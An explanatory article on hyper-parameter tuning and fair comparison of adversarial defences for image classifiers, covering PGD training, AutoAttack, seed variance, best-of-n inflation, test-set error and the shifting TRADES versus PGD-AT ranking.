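# Tuning adversarial defences: why published comparisons are hard to trust and how to make them fairer

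## What tuning a defence involves and where a comparison can go wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker adds a pattern to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier names the wrong object. An adversarial defence is a way of training or running a model so that such changes do not alter its answer. Researchers have proposed many defences, usually with a table in which the new one scores higher than earlier ones. But every defence has settings that somebody had to choose, and the choice can move the score by several points. Readers therefore need to know how much of the gain comes from the defence and how much from the choice of settings.

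### Attack and defence as one problem

A defender first has to specify which changes to an image the defence should withstand, usually by setting a limit, epsilon, on their size. Under the most common measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, an epsilon of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Most of the figures below use that limit on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

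Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change to the image, and L for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that most increases the loss on that image. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for weights that keep the average loss low under these worst-case changes.

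Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point within epsilon of the image, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step that way. If the step goes past the limit, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection". It repeats this for a set number of steps, ten in PGD-10. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Training on the altered images in place of the originals is plain adversarial training (PGD-AT), the usual baseline for new defences. The fast gradient sign method is a related attack that takes one big step, so it needs less computation.

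### What a robustness score measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An image that survives the attack may be safe, or the attack may have missed a change that would have worked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust networks, point out that true robust accuracy is intractable to compute in general, so an attack gives only an upper bound on it. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, because it counts only the images for which a proof shows that no allowed change causes a misclassification.

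The two bounds are occasionally close. One network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a proved lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy. The strongest attack that Croce and Hein (2020) ran on it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The gap is usually much wider, especially for networks not trained for certification.

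Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, now a standard test. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The user has nothing to tune. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published networks, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One network was reported at 66.9%, and the same network scored 26.93% under AutoAttack.

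### The settings of a training run

Hyper-parameters are the settings a researcher fixes before training starts, and a configuration is one complete set of values for them. Some apply to almost any neural network: the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), weight decay (how strongly each update pulls the weights towards zero), the batch size (how many images go into one update) and the number of epochs, or passes over the training data. Others are specific to one defence, such as the weight on an extra robustness term in its loss. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a comparison of fast adversarial training methods, keeps the two kinds in separate files, with one file common to all methods and one for each method.

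The best value for a setting can differ between two training methods, even when the setting has the same name in both. Adversarial training often follows a phase of ordinary training, and in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) found that the learning rate, momentum and batch size that suit one phase need not suit the other.

The shared settings are easy to overlook, and they turn out to matter a lot. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed what 21 adversarial training methods had used on CIFAR-10. Training ran from 30 epochs to 300, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and weight decay took three different values. They then trained PGD-AT on one architecture and varied only the weight decay:

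| Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 |

That is nearly six points of robust accuracy from a setting that no one would call a defence.

Two runs in the same configuration still differ because the starting weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the attack are chosen at random. A number called the seed fixes those choices, so runs that differ only in seed show how much a method's results vary by chance. The network also changes during training, so results depend on which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, is tested. In adversarial training, the difference between checkpoints can be large. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network with PGD-AT. Its robust accuracy reached 56.8%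 shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

The data used to choose a configuration and checkpoint should not also be used for the final score, so researchers usually split the data into three sets. They train the network on the training set, compare configurations and checkpoints on the validation set, and leave the test set untouched until the end. If they choose using the test set, the reported score includes any luck that helped the chosen configuration and checkpoint do well on that set.

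### From search range to reported number

Each number in a results table depends on the search range (which values the researchers allowed), the tuning budget (how many configurations they tried, or how much computing they used), the selection rule (the score and data they used to pick a winner), the run they reported, and the attack they used to score it. Any of these can differ between two methods.

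The range of values searched can bias a comparison. If researchers try weight decays up to 0.0005 for a new defence but leave the baseline at 0.0002, the value Mądry and colleagues used, the baseline starts 3.47 points behind, based on the figures above. This can happen by accident, because the old value comes with the old code.

The tuning budgets can be even more unequal. Suppose a new defence has three settings to tune (learning rate, weight decay and the weight on its robustness term) and its author tries every combination of five values for each, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 configurations. The author reports the best of these and compares it with a baseline trained only in the configuration that an old paper happened to use. The table gives one number for each method, so readers can't tell from it that the new defence was tried in 125 configurations and the baseline in only one.

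Some of the gap may be due to the defence, and some may be due to learning rate and weight decay. The baseline has these two settings as well, but it was run with only one combination of them, when the same grid would have allowed 25. Some of the gap is also luck, because the highest of 125 noisy scores tends to be higher than the same configuration would score again (the next section calculates by how much). Tuning the baseline over its 25 combinations would fix the unequal treatment of the shared settings. To deal with the luck, researchers could retrain both winners with new seeds and score them on data not used to choose them.

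It would also take a lot of computing time, whereas copying the baseline's settings requires no tuning runs. One PGD-AT run on CIFAR-10 took Pan and Yao 6,954 seconds of GPU time, so 125 runs of that length would occupy one GPU for ten days, and repeating each with three seeds would take a month.

Some papers do describe their tuning effort. *SORA* (2026), which presents a fast training method, used one fixed set of values for that method on every dataset and architecture, and gave many of the baselines at least as much search time as the new method had. That is about as generous to the baselines as one could ask on time, but a reader cannot tell from search time alone whether the search covered the right values.

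The selection rule can decide a close comparison. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its method with a strong rival at two checkpoints. Under AutoAttack, the new method leads by 51.00% to 50.72% at the best checkpoint and by 50.71% to 50.70% at the final one. The paper's main claim concerns the trade-off with clean accuracy, where the lead holds at both checkpoints. If one method stops at its best checkpoint while the other trains to the end, the rule can create a much larger gap. Rice and colleagues measured a difference of 8.2 points between these two choices for the same method.

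An author may report the mean over several seeds, the only run, or the luckiest one. Pan and Yao trained every method with three seeds, and ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. An author who trained ELLE once might have published a respectable defence or a broken one, depending on the seed. The same three networks averaged 47.19% under a 50-step PGD attack, which looks fine, so the choice of attack mattered too.

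How much these choices matter depends on the claim. Someone who wants one robust network to use can search as widely as they like and keep the best one, provided they then measure it on fresh data with a strong attack. But a claim that one *method* is better than another is about what other people will get when they train with it, so the baseline's search range, budget, selection rule and seeds all matter.

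### Why robustness is harder to tune than accuracy

Each tuning trial takes more computation with adversarial training than with ordinary training. With PGD-10, each update of the weights needs ten gradient computations to build the attack before the one used for the update itself. Mendes and colleagues measured an overhead of up to seven times ordinary training in the models they tested, and tuning multiplies that overhead by the number of configurations. Adversarial methods also differ widely from one another. In Pan and Yao's comparison, PGD-AT took about 3.5 times as long as single-step training. A fixed amount of computing therefore allows fewer configurations for the slower method, which is often the baseline.

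There are also two scores to improve, and they often pull against each other. Mendes and colleagues combined them into one target,

$$\lambda \cdot \text{clean error} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{adversarial error},$$

with λ set to 0.5. The choice of λ can settle who wins. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results a method called GAT has 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% under AutoAttack, and another, NuAT, has 80.98% and 50.10%. On robust accuracy alone NuAT is ahead. GAT overtakes it as soon as λ exceeds about 0.19. Tuning on clean accuracy alone, the habit from ordinary machine learning, can go badly wrong: in the weight-decay table above it would pick 0.0002, for a lead of 0.07 points that may well be noise, and throw away 3.47 points of robustness.

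The score itself is only a bound, and it changes with the attack. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied two kinds of attacker who cannot see inside the network. One builds adversarial examples on a substitute network to use against the target, and the other sends the target many inputs and learns from its answers. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to the first attacker by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to the second by up to 28%. The best learning rate therefore depends on which attacker the defence is meant to resist.

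### Tuning the defence and tuning the attack

A defence's reported robustness rises with the effort spent tuning the defence and falls with the effort spent on the attack used to test it. In most papers the same people do both jobs, and they have a strong incentive to be more thorough with the defence.

The central advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is that researchers who have built a defence must then try as hard as they can to show that it does not work. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because other people chose those defaults against other defences. Attack settings can change success rates by orders of magnitude. Most can be changed in a direction that only makes the attack stronger, such as using more steps, so researchers who are unsure should choose the stronger value.

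They also asked authors to quote an older defence at its accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has since run on it, so a defence that claimed 99% but later fell to 80% should be quoted at 80%. This is plainly right, but it gives the new defence an advantage, because only its own authors have attacked it, while the old one has faced years of attacks from others. Running AutoAttack on every defence in the table removes much of that advantage, but not all of it. A defence may happen to resist AutoAttack's four attacks and still be vulnerable to others, so Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for a specific defence.

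There is no comparable standard for training defences. The *RobustBench* leaderboard fixes the attack and the epsilon, but entrants choose their own architecture, training data and training settings. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, reports that 26.5% of robust CIFAR-10 models used additional data. A high rank on such a leaderboard is therefore good evidence about the network but much weaker evidence about the method that produced it.

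## How far the best of several runs overstates a defence

An author who trains a defence ten times and publishes the best score will usually report a higher number than other people get from running the same code once. The gap depends on the number of runs and how widely their scores vary. It can be calculated the same way for tuning, where the runs differ in settings as well as seeds.

### The expected maximum

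Suppose that each run's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Below, "spread" always means a standard deviation.) With two runs, the higher score is the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average comes to μ in expectation. The difference between the two scores is normal with mean zero and spread σ√2, and the expected size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is its spread times √(2/π). On average, then, the higher of the two scores is

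$$\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi} \;=\; \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \;\approx\; \mu + 0.56\,\sigma .$$

For n runs, write each score as μ + σZ, where Z has mean 0 and spread 1. The largest Z lies below some value z only if all n of them do. This happens with probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single Z lies below z. The derivative of Φ(z)ⁿ is the probability density of the maximum, so

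$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + m_n\,\sigma, \qquad m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where φ is the bell curve, the derivative of Φ. Numerical integration gives these values:

| Number of runs, n | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_n | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.59 |

The inflation grows slowly with n. Going from 10 runs to 20 adds only a third of σ, so the noisiness of the method usually matters more than the exact number of runs. There is also a ceiling. For any t > 0,

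$$e^{t\,m_n} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_i Z_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_i}\big] = n\,e^{t^2/2},$$

and setting t = √(2 ln n) gives m_n ≤ √(2 ln n). Nothing in that argument needs the runs to be independent, so even related runs cannot push the expected inflation past 2.45σ for n = 20.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, published enough reruns to check the formula. Their defence, ADR, replaces the hard training labels with softer ones computed from an averaged copy of the network. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 five times with PGD-AT alone and five times with ADR added, then attacked each trained network with 100-step PGD.

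| | PGD-AT | PGD-AT with ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the five runs (%) | 52.80, 52.28, 52.74, 52.55, 52.63 | 55.13, 54.88, 54.92, 54.91, 54.73 |
| Mean | 52.60 | 54.91 |
| Spread | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Best run minus mean | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Formula: 1.16 × spread | 0.24 | 0.17 |

(These spreads use a divisor of n − 1, as is usual for a small sample. The paper divides by n and gets 0.18 and 0.13.) The formula works about as well as one could hope with five runs.

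ADR leads the baseline by 2.31 points if we compare means and by 2.33 if we compare best runs, so taking the best run inflates both scores by almost the same amount. Comparing ADR's best run with the baseline's mean would increase the lead to 2.53. The clean accuracies in the paper's main results match the first run in each column, which happened to be the most robust of the five for both methods. The main results therefore probably show the best of five runs for both methods, which keeps the comparison fair.

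### Splitting a winning score into quality and luck

When researchers tune a defence, some of their configurations really are better than others, and the winner's lead is partly deserved. Let qᵢ be the real quality of configuration i, meaning how far its long-run average score lies above or below that of the average configuration. Let eᵢ be the noise in the one score that the researchers see:

$$S_i = \mu + q_i + e_i, \qquad q_i \sim N(0,\tau^2), \quad e_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

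If quality and noise are independent, the scores have spread √(τ² + σ²), and the best of n exceeds the mean by m_n√(τ² + σ²) in expectation. For normal variables, the expected noise in a score is a fixed share of its distance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_i \mid S_i] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(S_i-\mu).$$

The researchers choose the winner by looking only at the scores, so the same share applies to the winner. Multiplying it by the expected excess gives

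$$\text{luck} = \frac{m_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{real quality} = \frac{m_n\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

If the real quality of 20 configurations has a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the winner should score 1.87 × √1.09 = 1.95 points above the average configuration. About 0.16 of that is luck, and the other 1.79 would remain in a fresh run.

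The picture changes as the configurations become more alike. With n = 20 and σ = 0.3 throughout:

| Real spread τ (points) | Winner's expected excess | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.63 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0 (one configuration, 20 seeds) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The bottom row shows what happens when an author picks the best of several seeds. The winner scores half a point above the method's average, entirely by chance. A useless defence would show the same gain as a good one, so the gain is no evidence about the method. In the top rows, the real differences between settings are so large that noise rarely decides the winner. Weight decay is one such setting, since Pang and colleagues' scores for three weight decays have a spread of 2.9 points.

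This has an awkward consequence for the earlier example of a defence tuned over 125 configurations against a baseline run in one. Suppose that the two methods are in truth equally good at every setting, with τ = 1 and σ = 0.3 again, and that the baseline's one configuration is an average one. The new defence should still come out 2.7 points ahead. Only 0.22 points of that are luck. The other 2.48 are a real improvement that came from tuning, and the baseline would have had it too if anyone had tuned it. Retraining the winner with new seeds would remove the 0.22 and leave the 2.48 standing. (A copied configuration is usually better than average, because somebody tuned it once, so the unearned lead would tend to be smaller than this.)

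Results from real searches do not follow a bell curve. Often many configurations fail outright and the good ones bunch together near a ceiling. If ten of the 20 fail and the other ten are equally good, the winner is the luckiest of ten, and luck accounts for 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 points, even though the spread over all 20 is very large. The relevant τ is therefore the real spread among the good configurations. An author who starts with a coarse search and then fine-tunes around the best point moves down the table, towards the rows where luck accounts for most of the winner's advantage.

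### How much adversarial training varies with the seed

All of this depends on σ, which was 0.1 to 0.2 points for PGD-AT and ADR on CIFAR-10 in Wu and colleagues' reruns. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports a similar spread on a harder problem, a version of CIFAR-100 in which some of the 100 classes have far fewer training images than others. Across five runs of its method, the spread was 0.15 points in accuracy under 20-step PGD, 0.27 points in clean accuracy, and 0.68 points in clean accuracy on the ten rarest classes.

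The noisiest of these cases comes from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), which studies attackers who can change only a few pixels, but by any amount, rather than the usual ℓ∞-limited attackers. Over three seeds, four training methods had spreads of 0.2 to 0.7 points. Some single-step methods are far less stable and collapse completely on some seeds, as ELLE did in Pan and Yao's comparison.

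These figures give a rough way to read a results table with one run per method. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2σ. With σ = 0.2 this is 0.28 points, so two equally good methods would differ by more than 0.55 points only about once in 20 comparisons. With σ = 0.7 the corresponding threshold is 1.9 points. ADR's lead of 2.3 points is well above the 0.55-point threshold.

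Some leads are no larger than the variation between runs. On the best checkpoints, Cho and colleagues report 18.73% robust accuracy for their method under AutoAttack and 18.58% for the nearest rival, AWP. That 0.15-point gap is no larger than the spread across runs of their own method, the only one they reran, and they measured that spread under the weaker PGD attack. Their main claim, however, is about the rare classes, where their method keeps 17.9% robust accuracy under PGD and the best rival keeps 12.4%, a gap too large for seed noise to explain.

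Zhong and colleagues offer two variants of their method, which differ in how the training attack computes its loss. Over three seeds, the variants average 63.0% and 62.1%, with spreads of 0.7 and 0.6. The difference of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.5, so three seeds are too few to say which variant is better. In the main results, the second variant scores 62.6%, half a point above its own mean. The best of three runs would exceed the mean by about that much on average (0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51), but a single unselected run could easily score that high too.

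### The error from a finite test set

The test images are also a sample. If a network's true robust accuracy is p, its score on N randomly drawn images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

Most robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are near 50%, where the standard error is 0.5 points for the full test set of 10,000 images and 1.6 points for 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy of 47% to 53%.

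Researchers sometimes use 1,000 images when the attack is slow. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) wanted one network to withstand attacks under three kinds of limit. For each kind, they ran a 100-step attack with ten random restarts on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Their defence adds random noise to the input, and they compared different noise distributions. When they trained with ℓ∞ attacks, Laplace noise scored 35.6% and Gaussian noise 31.9%. When they trained with another kind of attack, the scores were 30.8% and 30.2%, a difference of six images.

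The standard error of a single score is too pessimistic for a comparison like this, because both networks faced the same images. An image that is easy for both, or hopeless for both, has no effect on the difference between them. Only the images on which they disagree count. If the first network alone is right on a share b of the images and the second alone on a share c, the difference in their scores is b − c, with a standard error of

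$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{N}} .$$

Suppose that two networks with similar scores disagree on 10% of the images. On 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is then 0.32 points, compared with 0.71 if each network were tested on a separate sample. On 1,000 images, the corresponding figures are 1.0 and 2.2. On this assumption, the gap of 3.7 points in Patil and colleagues' first comparison is nearly four standard errors, and the six-image gap in the second is about half of one. They cite both results in calling Laplace noise distinctly superior, but only the first supports the claim. The 10% is a guess, though. Readers would need the results for each image to work out the real figure, and a table of percentages does not include them.

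Disagreement between networks also explains part of the spread between seeds. If two runs of one method disagree on 10% of 10,000 images, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, their scores would show a spread of about 0.22 points even if they were equally robust over many more images. Wu and colleagues measured a similar spread. Part of an unusually high score may therefore come from a network happening to suit these 10,000 images.

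*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of how ordinary accuracy varies with the seed. Picard (2021) trained a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the best seed beat the worst by 0.5. (Fifty normal draws should span about 4.5 standard deviations, so a gap of this size is expected.) He considered this worrying because researchers commonly treat half a point on ImageNet as a significant advance. Jordan (2023) tested whether seeds that do well on one test set also do well on another, and found a correlation of only 3.1%. The networks differed little in their real accuracy, and most of the apparent variation came from the choice of test images.

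### Ten seeds of one small network

Le and Cao asked the same question about certified robustness and got a very different answer. They trained ten copies of a four-layer residual network on MNIST, changing only the seed, and another ten on photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task is to say whether the picture contains frost. They then gave each network's first 100 test images to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within epsilon alters the network's answer. Their score is the share of images for which it found a proof within five minutes. (This differs slightly from certified accuracy, because the answer that survives need not be the right one.)

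On MNIST, the ten networks had almost the same accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a spread of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness varied by up to 83 points. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the networks' scores on the first 50 images and their scores on the other 50.

| Images | Epsilon | Mean certified (%) | Spread over ten seeds | Correlation between halves |
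|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Le and Cao compared these spreads with the largest gain in each of 11 papers, published from 2019 to 2026, that claim to improve certified robustness. The gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Every gain is smaller than 11.8, the largest spread on the Mars images, and far smaller than 28.9. Le and Cao conclude that the gains are probably unconvincing.

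It is fair to criticise the 11 papers for giving readers no way to judge the noise, but the spreads measured on the ten networks do not transfer easily to the methods in those papers. The ten networks had ordinary training, with no adversarial examples and no loss term that rewards a proof, so nothing in the training pushed different seeds towards the same robustness. The methods in the 11 papers aim at certified robustness directly, and the section on certified training gives seed spreads for methods of that kind.

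The size of the MNIST figure also depends heavily on the epsilon at which Le and Cao measured it. As epsilon grows, each network's certified share falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero, and changing the seed shifts this curve left or right. Where the curve is steep, a small shift changes the certified share a lot. On MNIST the mean drops by 59 points between epsilon 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points at 0.007 therefore corresponds to networks that differ by roughly 0.001, a seventh, in the size of change they can provably withstand. That difference is real, but it sounds much less extreme than 28.9 points. At an epsilon where the ten networks are all close to 100% or all close to zero, the spread would have to be small.

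The Mars figure has a different problem. The spread is between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six epsilons, and 11.8 at the sixth. Comparing the 11 gains with the largest of six noisy spreads repeats, on a small scale, the error this section describes. Five of the 11 gains are larger than a more typical spread of 6 points. Le and Cao did test whether the true Mars spread exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain, and got a p-value of 0.046. That would be weak evidence even for a single epsilon fixed in advance, and the p-value isn't corrected for choosing the most extreme of six.

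Two further choices affect how much more robustness varies than accuracy. Le and Cao stopped each training run once its test accuracy reached a set level, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on Mars, which by itself would make the accuracies nearly equal. Images also count as not certified if the verifier ran out of time on them, so part of the spread in robustness may reflect how hard each network is to analyse. Still, changing the seed can change certified robustness a great deal while barely changing accuracy, so reporting only the accuracy of several seeds does not show that robustness is stable.

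The last column of the table is the most useful part of the study, because it helps distinguish networks that are really better from those that were lucky with the test images. On MNIST the correlations are almost perfect, so a network that does well on one half of the images does well on the other. Jordan's explanation for ordinary accuracy does not hold here, because the ten networks really do differ and more test images would not remove the spread.

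On Mars the answer is less clear. Le and Cao stress the lowest of six correlations, 0.31, but the highest is 0.83. With only ten networks, the 95% interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. If 0.31 is taken at face value, the usual correction, 2r/(1 + r), raises it to 0.47, because a score on all 100 images is more reliable than one on 50. About 47% of the variance in scores would then reflect lasting differences between the networks. The best of ten seeds should score about 1.54 × 5.9 = 9.1 points above the mean. On new images that lead would shrink to about 4.3 points, so the original score would overstate the defence by about 4.8.

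### A lucky network and a good method

Even when seeds differ that much, Le and Cao argue against training ten networks, verifying them all and using the best. The verifier's proof for the chosen network holds however the others turned out, but they argue that choosing it this way amounts to tuning the seed as if it were a hyper-parameter, after the validation stage. They add that a large gain from the seed alone gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of its task, and that the luck may not carry over to new data.

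These objections matter less to someone who needs a network to use. A proof about an image stays valid no matter how many other networks the author discarded. Only the percentage needs to be measured again on new images, and on MNIST, where the halves agree closely, the chosen network would keep nearly all of its lead.

Even if many fresh images confirm the best run's lead, that lead isn't evidence about the training method. Anyone who trains with the method again starts from a new seed, so they should expect the mean result across runs.

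Training ten times and keeping the best run is itself a method, but it takes ten times as much compute, and a fair comparison has to give the rival method ten runs as well. Even then, the result favours the noisier method. Suppose two methods have the same mean, but one has a spread of 0.1 points and the other 0.7. The best of ten runs will be about 0.15 points above the mean for the first and 1.08 for the second, so the second appears to win by more than 0.9 points. Someone who can train only once gains nothing on average by choosing the second method, and takes a bigger risk of a bad result.

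Wu and colleagues' ten runs are better evidence about a method than any single best score. The worst of the five ADR runs (54.73%) beats the best of the five baseline runs (52.80%). If the two methods were equally good, all five ADR runs would beat all five baseline runs only once in 252 times. However, the reruns varied only the seed. Wu and colleagues searched a grid of values for ADR's own two settings and trained both methods with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The weight decay was 0.0005, the value that did best for PGD-AT in Pang and colleagues' test, so that setting, at least, did not put the baseline at a disadvantage. Running more seeds would not show whether other shared values would have suited the baseline better.

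## TRADES against plain adversarial training, a ranking that changed with the settings

In 2019 and 2020, three research groups compared PGD-AT with a newer method called TRADES. TRADES did better in the first and third comparisons, and PGD-AT did better in the second. The groups had chosen different values for settings that both methods share, mainly the weight decay and the point at which training stops. None of them seems to have made a mistake.

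### The 2019 claim

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They began by splitting a network's errors under attack into two kinds. Clean error is the share of images the network gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed change pushes them across. The robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy, is the sum of the two.

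Reducing either clean error or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points on a line, where the correct label switches between positive and negative every ε. A classifier that learns this pattern perfectly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any point into the next stretch. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

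PGD-AT trains on altered images with their correct labels and does not treat the two kinds of error separately. TRADES has a term for each:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\, L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} K\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x, and K measures how much two lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises the network when an allowed change shifts its answer, whether or not that answer was right. TRADES searches for the worst change with PGD, starting a tiny random distance from the image because the slope of K is zero at the image.

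The weight β sets the balance, and a larger β usually gives more robust accuracy and less clean accuracy (a later section treats it as a choice of point on a curve). Zhang and colleagues reported these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

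With β = 6, TRADES led by 9.57 points. Its clean error was 2.4 points higher than the baseline's, but its boundary error was 12 points lower (28.3% against 40.3%). A TRADES entry also won a public robustness competition at NeurIPS 2018 that drew about 2,000 submissions.

### Early stopping and the first reversal

In the PGD-AT run by Rice and colleagues described in the first section, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6%. They call this decline robust overfitting. After the learning rate drops, the network keeps getting more robust on its training images but becomes less robust on new ones. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so people are used to training for as long as their compute allows.

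Rice and colleagues found the same decline on every dataset they tried. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, PGD-AT lost 6.7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. Monitoring clean accuracy does not always reveal the decline. On ImageNet, clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points, but in the CIFAR-10 run it rose by half a point while robust accuracy fell by 8.2.

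TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues ran its released code on a longer schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. The original TRADES network mostly avoided this overfitting. Zhang and colleagues' paper describes 100 epochs of training, but their code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. Mądry and colleagues' recipe for PGD-AT runs for all 200 epochs.

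Rice and colleagues then took the best checkpoint of a PGD-AT run as well. It scored 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, about a point more than the published TRADES result. Stopping early raised PGD-AT's score by 8.2 points, which could account for most of TRADES's 9.57-point lead from 2019. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD-AT.

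The result also depends on which checkpoints one compares. These are the robust accuracies from their fuller set of CIFAR-10 results:

| | Best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 55.0 | 49.4 |

PGD-AT leads by 1.8 points at the best checkpoint, and TRADES leads by 0.8 points at the end of training. That final lead is doubtful because Rice and colleagues also quote 49.4% next to a score from Zhang and colleagues' attack, which is about a point milder than their own attack. The two final networks may be equally robust.

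The networks may also have differed in size. Rice and colleagues say they used the TRADES architecture and give its depth as 28 layers, but Zhang and colleagues give 34. If the difference is real, it probably helped TRADES a little, since deeper networks tend to be more robust.

### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each method using the test set, so the chosen checkpoints' scores could include some luck. They checked how much this mattered with PGD-AT on ResNet-18, a smaller network, by picking the checkpoint that did best on 1,000 training images set aside for validation. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

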